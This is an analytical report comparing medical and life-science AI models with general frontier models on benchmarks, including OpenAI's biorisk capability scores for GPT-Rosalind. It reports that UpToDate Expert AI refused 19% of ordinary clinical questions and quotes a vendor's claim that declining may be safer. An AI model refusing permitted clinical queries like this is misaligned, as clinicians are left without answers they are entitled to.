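The later version of MedGemma 4B improved much more on patient-record questions like those in its training data than on a different set. Google had added 9,809 question-and-answer pairs to its training from EHRQA, which asks about computer-generated patient records. On new EHRQA questions, it scored 89.6%, up from 67.6% for the first version. On EHRNoteQA, which asks about real hospital discharge summaries, it scored 80.4%, up from 79.4%. Gemma 3 4B, the base model, scored 78.0% on EHRNoteQA, so two rounds of medical training had raised the score by 2.4 points on 962 questions, a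 gain small enough that it could be chance.

MedGemma 1.5 scored 69.1% on MedQA, 18.4 points above Gemma 3's score from 2025, although Google changed its prompts between the two tests. Its PubMedQA score fell to 67.6%, slightly below Gemma 3's.

By then a newer general model had overtaken MedGemma 1.5 on exam questions. Alibaba released Qwen3 VL 4B, which is about the same size and also reads images, roughly half a year after Gemma 3. With no medical specialisation, it scored 76.8% on MedQA and beat MedGemma 1.5 on all six medical exam tests in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*. It did far worse on images, scoring 41.8% against MedGemma 1.5's 70.0% on microscope slides and 41.9% against 76.8% on eye disease. Waiting for a better general model would have worked better than fine-tuning for exam questions, but much worse for images.

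### MedGemma 2

Google announced MedGemma 2 on December 3, 2026 (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*). The larger of its two versions, 26B, uses only about 4 billion of its weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. The smaller, E4B, can run on a phone. Both can use tools, so they can search a patient's records or write code to calculate a clinical score. The training data covers health records, medical literature, most kinds of medical image, heart tracings and videos of surgery.

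The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026) lists Google's scores for MedGemma 2 on two tests. In MedAgentBench, the model does tasks such as searching records and placing medical orders. MedCalc-Bench Verified tests clinical formulas.

| Test | Version | Gemma 4 | MedGemma 2 | Gain over the base | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 26B | 81.3 | 86.3 | +5.0 | 27% |
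| MedAgentBench | E4B | 48.7 | 53.3 | +4.6 | 9% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | 26B | 66.2 | 72.8 | +6.6 | 20% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | E4B | 37.9 | 59.1 | +21.2 | 34% |

Faisal (2026) adds in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* that the 26B scores on MedAgentBench come from Google's own tests with thinking mode on. The large E4B gain on formulas may come as much from better arithmetic or practice at writing code as from medical knowledge.

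Google used neither test for the first MedGemma, so we can't tell from these figures whether medical training adds more or less than it did in 2025. The closest earlier test is the simulated-doctor test, on which MedGemma 27B gained 10.8 points on the unfamiliar cases. The MedAgentBench gain was smaller, at five points, but it cut the base model's errors by 27%, compared with 17% for the earlier gain. MedAgentBench and the simulated-doctor test also measure different skills.

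The small MedGemma 2 scored 82.3% on MedQA, against 69.1% for its predecessor, according to *MedGemma 2* (2026) by the Spanish medical news site Redacción Médica. This 13-point rise is of little help in measuring the effect of medical training, because the two models have different base models. It combines Google's progress from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 with any change in how much the medical training helped.

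### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers have confirmed that MedGemma improves on its base model, though not always by as much as Google reported. Buskila measured a 6.8-point gain for the 4B model, about half the gain Google reported on MedQA.

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a survey, found a relative gain of about 17%. This is closer to Google's own scores for the 4B model on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, which average out to a relative gain of 18%. Qwen3 8B, the general model that came out ahead in the survey, has twice as many weights as MedGemma 4B. But size can't fully explain its lead, since Qwen3 VL 4B also beat MedGemma 1.5 on exam questions.

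The survey's researchers also built MR-Bench, a test based on real hospital data, because exam questions often leave out context that a clinician would need. Even advanced general models did much worse on MR-Bench's clinical decisions than on exams. A gain on MedQA is therefore weak evidence of a similar gain in hospital work, and MedGemma 1.5's small improvement on real discharge summaries is consistent with this.

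### Why the gains were larger than before

Private clinical data can explain only some of the improvement. Google's medical training text in 2025 came from existing question collections and the teacher model, not private hospital records, so such records can't explain the MedQA gains. For chest X-rays, Google trained only on MIMIC-CXR, a public set of about 231,000 images with reports. Private data probably mattered more for microscope slides and skin images, where Google had large internal collections, and for the scans in MedGemma 1.5.

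Distillation is a more likely cause of the gains on text. Google documents that it used a stronger teacher, but how much of the gain came from the teacher has to be inferred. If most of it did, MedGemma was partly catching up with larger general models. Qwen3 VL's score supports this, since it shows how much a 4B model could still improve on MedQA without specialising in medicine.

The new images are the best explanation for the image gains of 2025. Those gains can't have come from a teacher in the same way, because Google left medical images out of the distillation stage. A general teacher would have added little, since Google's much larger general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 42.7% on the microscope slides and 27.7% on eye disease. Google also found that reinforcement learning on images generalised better than supervised fine-tuning.

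Google had another advantage over the makers of most earlier medical models because it had also made the base model. It could mix medical data into Gemma 3's original training data and repeat the original post-training recipe. This probably helped MedGemma avoid the damage to instruction-following that spoiled the scores of models such as BioMedGPT-LM. An outside team with only Gemma 3's published weights would have lacked the full training data and the same teacher model.

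Google also trained finished MedGemma models on single narrow tasks, which is easier for outsiders to copy. One pass of supervised fine-tuning raised MedGemma 4B's F1 score for classifying tissue images from 32.8 to 94.5. For EHRQA, a test of questions about patient records, Google ran reinforcement learning on MedGemma 27B with 10,437 questions about 42 computer-generated patients, few enough to fit in a single training file on OpenAI's service. Gemma 3 27B scored 84.2%, and general medical training raised that to 86.3%, removing 13% of the errors. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.6%, removing 53% of the remaining errors. The 19 test patients were not in the training data, but their questions were of the same 42 types as the training questions, so the model might not do as well on a real hospital's records.

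## Specialist clinical systems against general frontier models

Before MedGemma, Google built medical specialists from its largest general models, and one of them held the record on MedQA, a test modelled on the US medical licensing exam, for much of 2023. A general model then overtook it. By 2026 the debate had shifted to commercial products that doctors use at work. Their makers don't reveal which models they run on, so researchers can compare the products with frontier models but can't measure how much they improve on their base models.

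### MedQA from 2022 to 2024

Google published Med-PaLM in December 2022. It was based on Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion weights that Google had already tuned to follow instructions. According to *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, about 17 points above the previous record. To make Med-PaLM, Google kept Flan-PaLM's weights fixed and used a few dozen examples from clinicians to learn only a short string of numbers to place in front of each question.

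This training did not raise the score on MedQA, where Med-PaLM got 67.2%, but it greatly improved the model's long written answers, which MedQA does not measure. Clinicians judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's long answers to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's, so the training reduced the share of answers that fell short of consensus by about 81%.

Med-PaLM 2 followed in May 2023. This time Google fine-tuned the model itself, on collections of medical questions that included MedQA's training set. The model scored 86.5%, which *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on judging harm in medical answers, still cites as a milestone. The 19-point rise reflects a newer base model, PaLM 2, and a new prompting method as well as the medical training. In that method, the model wrote several answers, read them and answered again.

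OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier. With five worked examples in the prompt and no medical specialisation, it scored 81.4%. In November 2023 Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft raised that to 90.2% by changing only how they prompted it, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* They called the method Medprompt, and it works like this:

1. GPT-4 answers the MedQA training questions and writes out its reasoning. The researchers throw away any explanation that ends in a wrong answer.
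2. For each test question, software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's own explanations.
3. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins. The shuffling offsets any habit of favouring, say, the first option.

GPT-4 with Medprompt made 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2, and its 3.7-point lead is larger than chance would explain. It did about as well on questions that Nori and colleagues had set aside while developing the method. GPT-4 still had help from medical data. Medprompt drew on the same MedQA training questions that Google had used for fine-tuning, but put them in the prompt instead of training the model on them.

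| Date | System | Medical specialisation | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | None | 67.6 |
| December 2022 | Med-PaLM | Learned prompt only | 67.2 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, five examples | None | 81.4 |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | Fine-tuned weights | 86.5 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Examples in the prompt | 90.2 |
| April 2024 | Med-Gemini | Fine-tuned weights, web search | 91.1 |

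Google retook the MedQA record in April 2024 with Med-Gemini, a medical version of its Gemini models that could search the web, but its lead over Medprompt was under a point and well within the margin of error. Clinicians who rechecked the test for Google found 7.4% of the questions unfit for use because they had missing information, wrong answer keys or more than one defensible answer. By then, MedQA had little room left to show further improvement. Later that year, OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model trained to reason before it answers, beat GPT-4 with Medprompt without using any of Medprompt's steps.

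### Two clinical products against three general models

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are chatbots for clinicians. OpenEvidence is free to verified US clinicians and earns money from advertising. UpToDate Expert AI costs an individual about $699 a year and belongs to Wolters Kluwer, which also owns UpToDate, a reference work that doctors already used. Both chatbots retrieve information from medical literature.

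On June 12, 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, most of them at the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health. They compared the two products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on three tests. The first was a random sample of 500 MedQA questions. The second was 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI built. Physicians wrote a checklist for marking the reply to each prompt, and three AI models marked the replies by majority vote.

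For the third test, the researchers took 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's in-house version of GPT during their work. Twelve US clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians scored each answer from the six systems, producing 1,800 annotations. The sixth system was Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

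The scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and Dennstädt's *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise. The MedQA margins below are 95% intervals calculated from the number of questions.

| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (0–100) | Real clinical questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 ± 1.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
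| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 ± 2.0 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 ± 2.6 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 ± 2.8 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |

On MedQA, only Gemini and GPT-5.2 had clear leads. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. The gaps on HealthBench are far too large to be due to chance, so any doubt about them is about what HealthBench measures.

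The clinicians' scores are the strongest evidence in the study. In their replies in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the researchers report that all 12 clinicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical products, and that every statistically significant difference was between the general models and the three lower-scoring systems. The clinicians agreed only weakly on single answers (0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although 89% to 95% of paired scores were within a point of each other. They found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts.

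The two products lost points for different reasons. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. In the clinicians' notes on low-scoring answers, it received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised writing but only four of the 20 about factual errors. GPT-5.2 and Claude had about as many complaints about factual errors, with three each. OpenEvidence also received 12 of the 33 complaints about missing safety information, so style wasn't its only problem. The notes were optional, and the researchers devised the categories after reading them.

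UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, while the general models refused 1% to 3%. Refusals presumably scored badly. If they got the lowest mark on everything, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.7, as good as Gemini's. If the clinicians gave refusals full marks for safety and the lowest mark for the rest, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.5, close to Claude's. The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reports that Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer argued that declining a vague or risky question may be safer.

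### What reviewers and vendors objected to

The first version of the paper included no scores from clinicians. It relied on MedQA and HealthBench, and an older OpenAI model was the only grader for HealthBench. One reviewer called the HealthBench evaluation circular, since OpenAI had made the test, the grader and one of the leading models being compared. The reviewer added that both tests were public, so the general models could have seen the answers in training.

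In response, the researchers added the 100 clinical questions, which had never been public, and replaced the single grader with three models from different companies. These were the same three models the study was testing. The reviewer agreed this was an improvement but wanted the clinicians' scores to be the main evidence, and the researchers agreed to describe HealthBench as supplementary. They also dropped a passage suggesting that the distinction between clinical and general models might become artificial.

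The researchers tested the clinical products on MedQA and HealthBench between September and November 2025. They updated the general models between drafts and tested the new ones in February 2026, when they retested the clinical products only on the third test, the clinical questions. The general models were therefore tested about three to five months later than the clinical products on MedQA and HealthBench, which gave them an advantage.

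Neither clinical product offered the researchers an API, a connection that lets software send questions automatically, so they typed every question into a web page by hand. They sent the questions to the general models through an API, with search turned on. A reviewer objected that web pages can add hidden instructions and length limits. The researchers replied that they had no alternative, and that hospitals can choose how to run a general model but must use the clinical products as supplied. This is a fair defence of comparing the products for buyers, but a weaker defence of a claim about the underlying models.

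OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study and asked the journal to retract it. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a report for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes the company's main charge, an undisclosed conflict of interest. OpenEvidence said the researchers had asked for API access to power a competing in-house product and wrote the paper after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as required. UpToDate complained that outsiders couldn't reproduce the sample, and the researchers had released only example questions. Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and the physician Adam Rodman, still found the clinical questions the most convincing part of the study, though Ghassemi thought general models had an advantage on those questions because they write more fluently.

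OpenEvidence's complaint about contamination is reasonable, but awkward for the company to make. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski notes that OpenEvidence had announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam a year earlier, and asks whether it would have dismissed the exam if it had scored badly.

Exam questions are also a poor match for how doctors use these products. *OpenEvidence* (2026), on the French-language site iamedicale.org, summarises a *JAMA* study of 271 million questions that US clinicians asked OpenEvidence. About a third were about treatment and 14% about diagnosis, while most published tests concentrate on diagnosis and exams. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

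### Two later tests that the clinical products won

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper came out, OpenEvidence asked another group of academics to run a new comparison, according to Palmer (2026) in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* Within weeks, the group had found the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. The physicians judged questions matched to their specialties and didn't know which system had written which answer. The study compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search.

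The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points (95% interval 18 to 31), Claude and Gemini were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still won more comparisons than it lost when its answer was shorter.

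The study's results warrant caution because OpenEvidence supplied the questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who replied. However, Feng and colleagues had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the physicians completed the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, by 23 points on accuracy compared with 34 among account holders.

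Both studies drew questions from HealthBench, and comparing those results helps explain the conflict. Feng and colleagues' physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to 187 of the questions by 14 points for accuracy. In the NYU study, AI graders using HealthBench's checklists scored OpenEvidence at least 14 points below every general model. The model versions and the questions drawn differed, but a reversal this large suggests that the marking method mattered as much as the questions.

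The third comparison was more independent. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated July 2026) tested systems on 100 real requests from physicians for a specialist's advice, plus 1,000 variants with altered details. Board-certified physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, so a system could lose points for recommending something harmful or for leaving out something the patient needed. The team kept part of the test private and found no sign that any system had memorised the public part.

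Four clinical products took part through APIs: OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. Palmer reports that they made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The general models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, according to *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026). The differences among the four products were small enough to be due to chance, but Doximity advertised that it had come first, and OpenEvidence disputed the score. UpToDate did not take part.

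Most of the severe errors were omissions, so the wording of the prompt mattered. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction that encouraged complete answers, the general models improved and the clinical products got worse, but the products stayed ahead as a group. The team also typed some cases into the products' web pages by hand, and every product it could compare scored lower that way than through its API. The two sets of tests were up to two months apart, so product updates may explain some of the difference in scores. The difference still suggests that the NYU researchers, who could use only the web pages, may have underestimated the clinical products.

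OpenEvidence announced its Darwin model in September 2026 and published its own comparison with three general models. Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions in the comparison correctly, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, so the top and bottom models were about six questions apart. These scores aren't directly comparable with earlier scores on the full test. OpenEvidence also reported that Darwin beat the same three models on the harder MedXpertQA, on a professional version of HealthBench and on NOHARM. Only research and institutional partners can use Darwin so far.

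### What this can reveal about fine-tuning

None of the 2026 comparisons isolates the effect of fine-tuning. A clinical product combines a language model with a search system, a library of medical texts, hidden instructions and a house style, and neither OpenEvidence nor UpToDate discloses its base model or training methods. The language models in some of these products may have had very little medical training. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) attributed the similar answers of competing products to their reliance on comparable foundation models.

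Google's AI Overview runs on a version of Gemini and has no medical specialisation, yet the NYU clinicians scored it 0.35 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly as far behind as OpenEvidence, at 0.38. Medical fine-tuning can't explain AI Overview's lower score, which may instead be due to a smaller model or the need to answer quickly. The clinical products may have fallen behind for similar reasons.

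The same caution applies to the tests the clinical products won. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for its users, and they gave the general models only limited clinical instructions. A good medical library and a prompt that asks for complete answers could produce much of the advantage on NOHARM. Neither requires a fine-tuning service, so a developer assessing such a service should not credit it with those gains.

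Although Med-PaLM is old, it still provides the cleanest evidence of what fine-tuning adds, because Google tested it against its base model, Flan-PaLM. To provide comparable evidence for Darwin, OpenEvidence would have to test Darwin and its base model with the same search system and instructions, and publish both scores.

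## GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences version of a frontier model

In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biology and drug research made by training its flagship general model, GPT-5.5, further on life sciences data. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the two models' scores on ten tests, the kind of comparison that is missing for OpenEvidence's Darwin. Four tests measure useful research work, and six measure abilities that could help someone misuse biology.

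Med-PaLM dates from 2022, and MedGemma's base models were small. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 shows what specialist training added to a leading general model in 2026.

OpenAI doesn't disclose how much data it trained GPT-Rosalind on or what method it used, so outsiders can't judge whether a customer with 50,000 examples could achieve as much. OpenAI ran the tests itself and designed all four research tests. It published no scores outside biology, saying that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is comparable to GPT-5.5 there, so readers can't check whether the model lost general knowledge, as MedGemma did.

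### Research tasks

MedChemBench covers medicinal chemistry, the work of turning molecules into drugs. Its tasks include reading chemical structures, predicting how potent or toxic a compound will be, and planning how to make it. In GeneBench, the model gets realistic data and must carry out a whole genomics analysis, including quality checks. LabWorkBench tests whether the model can link a change in a real laboratory protocol to its effect on the experiment. LifeSciBench consists of broader research tasks from practising scientists.

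| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Gain over the base | Share of errors removed | Change in tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | 25.1 | 27.5 | +2.4 | 3% | −7% |
| GeneBench | 20.4 | 21.6 | +1.2 | 2% | −31% |
| LifeSciBench | 58.8 | 63.4 | +4.6 | 11% | +3% |
| LabWorkBench | 55.8 | 63.2 | +7.4 | 17% | −5% |

The gains on MedChemBench and GeneBench are small enough that they could be due to chance. If each model answered each question once, a test would need about 2,600 questions for a 2.4-point lead at this level to be convincing, and about 340 for the LabWorkBench gain.

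The clearest change on GeneBench was in the length of the answers. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 used 16,721 tokens per task on average, and GPT-5.5 used 24,270. OpenAI's *Rosalind* product page advertises a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on this test, a figure that follows from dividing each model's score by its tokens:

(21.6 / 16,721) ÷ (20.4 / 24,270) = 1.537

The score itself rose by only 6% in relative terms. The rest of the 53.7% comes from shorter answers, which save time and computing but are not a gain in ability.

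All four gains are small beside MedGemma's on MedQA. MedGemma had a stronger teacher model, whereas GPT-5.5 was already OpenAI's flagship. GPT-5.5's general training had also probably covered much of the published biology that a specialist model would be trained on. The largest of the four gains was on LabWorkBench, which uses proprietary data on real laboratory work that a general model is less likely to have been trained on. MedGemma likewise gained more on medical images than on exam questions.

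The proprietary data also protects LabWorkBench from ordinary contamination, but it doesn't rule out a close match between the test and the extra training, because OpenAI chose the material for both. In its June announcement, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, OpenAI describes using LifeSciBench to guide its improvements to the model. Some of the gain may therefore reflect practice at that style of task.

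### Two ways to score LifeSciBench

OpenAI's introduction to LifeSciBench gives both models much lower scores than the system card does. GPT-Rosalind scores 36.1% in the introduction and 63.4% in the system card, while GPT-5.5 scores 25.7% and 58.8%.

LifeSciBench has 750 tasks, each with an expert's marking scheme that gives an answer credit for every criterion it meets. The 36.1% and 25.7% are pass rates, meaning the share of tasks on which a model earned at least 70% of the credit. A model can also be scored by its average credit across all the tasks.

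The figures in the system card are probably averages of partial credit. OpenAI labels them pass@1, which normally means the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, but they are far too high to match the published pass rate. They also differ slightly from the published averages, where GPT-Rosalind's average credit on the 750 tasks was 57.6%. OpenAI may have changed the tasks between the two rounds of testing, since the June announcement describes six areas of work and the published benchmark has seven.

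A small rise in average credit can produce a much larger rise in the pass rate. If a model meets six of ten equally weighted criteria on a task, and seven after further training, its credit rises by only ten points but the task goes from failed to passed. The pass rate rose by 10.4 points while average credit rose by 4.6, which would make sense if many of GPT-5.5's answers had fallen just short of the pass mark. The two gains are closer when measured as shares of errors removed, at 14% for the pass rate and 11% for average credit.

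The rise in the pass rate is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% margin of error on the difference is about five points with 750 tasks. The pass rate may also be the more useful figure for a safety case, because a partly correct research plan can be worthless, and a modest improvement can turn many failing plans into working ones.

GPT-Rosalind came first among the five models on the benchmark, although there were 171 tasks that none of them passed. R&D World notes that the comparison leaves out Anthropic's Claude models. The results therefore measure GPT-Rosalind's gain over GPT-5.5 well but don't show that it leads all frontier models.

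### Tests of dangerous ability

OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 a risk rating of High in biology and chemistry, the same rating it had already given GPT-5.5 and below the top level, Critical. The extra training did change some of the scores behind the rating, though. OpenAI set a level of concern in advance for the two design tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Gain over the base | OpenAI's level of concern |
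|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 44.1 | 53.3 | +9.2 | None given |
| Biorisk knowledge | 78.3 | 81.1 | +2.8 | None given |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 37.3 | 36.4 | −0.9 | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7 | 51.2 | −2.5 | None given |
| Protein binding | 0.4 | 3.1 | +2.7 | 50 |
| DNA design | 13.8 | 13.6 | −0.2 | 80 |

The largest gain was on TroubleshootingBench, which tests practical knowledge that scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down. Scientists with PhDs wrote 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that are not available online. For each protocol, they wrote three questions, each describing a subtle mistake and the failed result, and the model had to find and correct the mistake.

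That makes 156 questions, few enough for luck to matter. Each model's score has a standard error of about four points, and the two errors combine:

√(0.441 × 0.559 / 156 + 0.533 × 0.467 / 156) = 0.056

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this standard error, or 11 points, so the 9.2-point gain could be chance if the two sets of answers were independent. They were almost certainly correlated, though, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the margin to about eight points, slightly less than the gain.

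The questions also came in groups of three, one group per protocol, which widens the margin of error again. If GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had learned something about a protocol, it would tend to do better on all three questions about it. Even a correlation of 0.2 between the gains on questions about the same protocol would make the margin as large as the gain. But neither score corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 156, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts or gave partial credit, either of which would reduce the noise. The gain is probably real, and the similar improvement on LabWorkBench makes that more likely, but it could be anywhere from a point or two to 17 points.

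ProtocolQA looks similar but uses well-known published procedures with glaring errors added. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 0.9 points lower than GPT-5.5, a difference of about one question out of 108. A general model has probably already read most of these procedures, which would leave specialist training little to add. The questions may also be limiting the scores, since more computing didn't raise GPT-5.5's score either.

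OpenAI's scores show GPT-Rosalind-5.5 below GPT-5.5 on three of the six risk tests, but two of those differences are trivial. On the DNA test, for example, the models differed by one prompt out of 550. OpenAI writes that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology troubleshooting.

Neither model came close to OpenAI's levels of concern on the design tests. In the DNA test, the models designed sequences to bind well to particular proteins, and OpenAI compared the results with those of a simple, freely available program. The level of concern was beating the program 80% of the time, and both models did so less than 14% of the time.

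Each problem in the protein test had five similar candidates. Specialist software had rated all five as promising, but only one had bound to its target in the laboratory. The model wasn't told how many would work. Given four attempts at each problem, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 solved 3.1%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. If a correct answer meant labelling all five candidates correctly, someone flipping a coin for each would solve about 12% of the problems in four attempts. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that the model had learned to recognise working proteins.

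### Refusals and the missing virology

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer some advanced biology questions that GPT-5.5 refuses, but still to refuse malicious requests for meaningful help with making a biological weapon. Beyond that training, OpenAI relies mainly on controlling who gets access. Organisations have to show that they do legitimate research, govern it well and can keep the model secure. OpenAI monitors use and can withdraw access, but GPT-Rosalind-5.5 doesn't have the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on OpenAI's more widely available models.

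Some of the measured gains could therefore come from a difference in how often the models refuse. OpenAI doesn't report how often either model refused during the tests. It also doesn't give scores for a version of GPT-5.5 with its refusals removed, though it did for gpt-oss. The published scores aren't enough to determine how large the effect of refusals is, but they do limit how large it is likely to be.

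Refusals could explain the whole nine-point gain on TroubleshootingBench only if GPT-5.5 refused about 17% of the questions (27 of 156) and did as well as GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on the rest. A 5% refusal rate would explain between two and three of the nine points. Some refusals are plausible, since virologists and microbiologists were among the scientists who supplied the protocols.

The test results suggest that refusals by GPT-5.5 did not account for much of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's gains. Refusals should have lowered GPT-5.5's scores most on the questions closest to dangerous work, those about virology and the stages of creating a biological threat. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the virology questions and only 2.8 points higher on the biological threat questions. Its second-largest gain was on LabWorkBench, which OpenAI built to represent ordinary laboratory work. Refusals may still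 have added a little to the gains, particularly on TroubleshootingBench.

OpenAI attributes the virology score to not having specifically trained the model on virology or on creating biological threats. The result suggests that training in nearby fields doesn't automatically improve virology troubleshooting, but it is weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve by training a model on virology directly. The biorisk knowledge result is limited in the same way, since GPT-Rosalind-5.5 made 13% fewer errors than the base model without targeted training. On that test, OpenAI had each model answer every question 32 times and took the most common answer, which removes much of the chance variation in a single attempt.

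### Specialist training against ten times the computing

Customers who want better answers from GPT-5.5 can also pay for more computing. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model, with the same weights, set to do more work in parallel before it answers. In the GPT-Rosalind tests, OpenAI gave it roughly ten times the usual computing budget. Comparing it with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 therefore shows whether specialist training or extra computing improves GPT-5.5 more.

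| Test | GPT-5.5 Pro | Gain from ten times the computing | Gain from life sciences training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 49.6 | +5.5 | +9.2 |
| Biorisk knowledge | 81.7 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 36.7 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.3 | +1.6 | −2.5 |
| Protein binding | 0.0 | −0.4 | +2.7 |
| DNA design | 16.5 | +2.7 | −0.2 |
| GeneBench | 33.2 | +12.8 | +1.2 |

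The two methods did about equally well on most of the risk tests. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 3.7 points higher than Pro on TroubleshootingBench, well within the margin of error, but it used about a tenth as much compute per answer.

On GeneBench, extra computing helped far more. Models typically fail this test by noticing a warning sign in the data but continuing with the wrong analysis. A model that works through a problem several times has more chances to catch this mistake. Thinking longer is less able to make up for lab knowledge that a model never learned, which may be why specialist training did relatively well on TroubleshootingBench.

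The GeneBench figure for Pro comes from separate runs, so some of its 12.8-point advantage may come from differences in test conditions. The advantage was also much smaller for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced on July 9, five weeks after GPT-Rosalind-5.5. On GeneBench-Pro, a later version of the test with 129 problems, Sol scored 28.7% at its highest reasoning setting and Sol Pro scored 31.5%. Parallel work probably adds less once a model is reasoning for as long as it can.

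GPT-5.5 Pro is a better starting point than GPT-5.5 for a developer writing a safety case, because anyone with access to Pro gets the benefit without training anything. The developer would also need to know whether the gains from fine-tuning and from Pro's computing budget add up, but OpenAI published no scores for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with that budget. If the gains added up fully on TroubleshootingBench, the combined model would score about 59%, almost 15 points above GPT-5.5.

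### The first GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched the series, named after Rosalind Franklin, on April 16, 2026, when the evidence for a gain was weaker. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) compares the first version with GPT-5.4 on LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks. The first version did better on six of the 11 tasks, which could easily happen if the two models were equally good.

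On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, the April version of GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%. If GPT-5.4 was its base model, life sciences training removed 7% of the errors. Models from other companies were much further behind, with Grok 4.2 at 69.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55.0%, but GPT-5.4 already had most of that lead, and even the older GPT-5 scored 72.8%.

The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics provided the closest thing to an outside test. It used biological sequences it had never published, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. The model's best submissions reached the 95th percentile on the prediction tasks. But counting only the best submissions overstates the model's typical performance, and a percentile doesn't show how much of the performance came from the specialist training.

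Few outsiders could have tested the model themselves in the first months, because it was in research preview and open only to approved organisations. On September 11, OpenAI made it available worldwide to organisations that pass its checks. OpenAI used MedChemBench to promote GPT-Rosalind-5.5 more than five months before it published a paper on the test, which it released on November 20 alongside *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*

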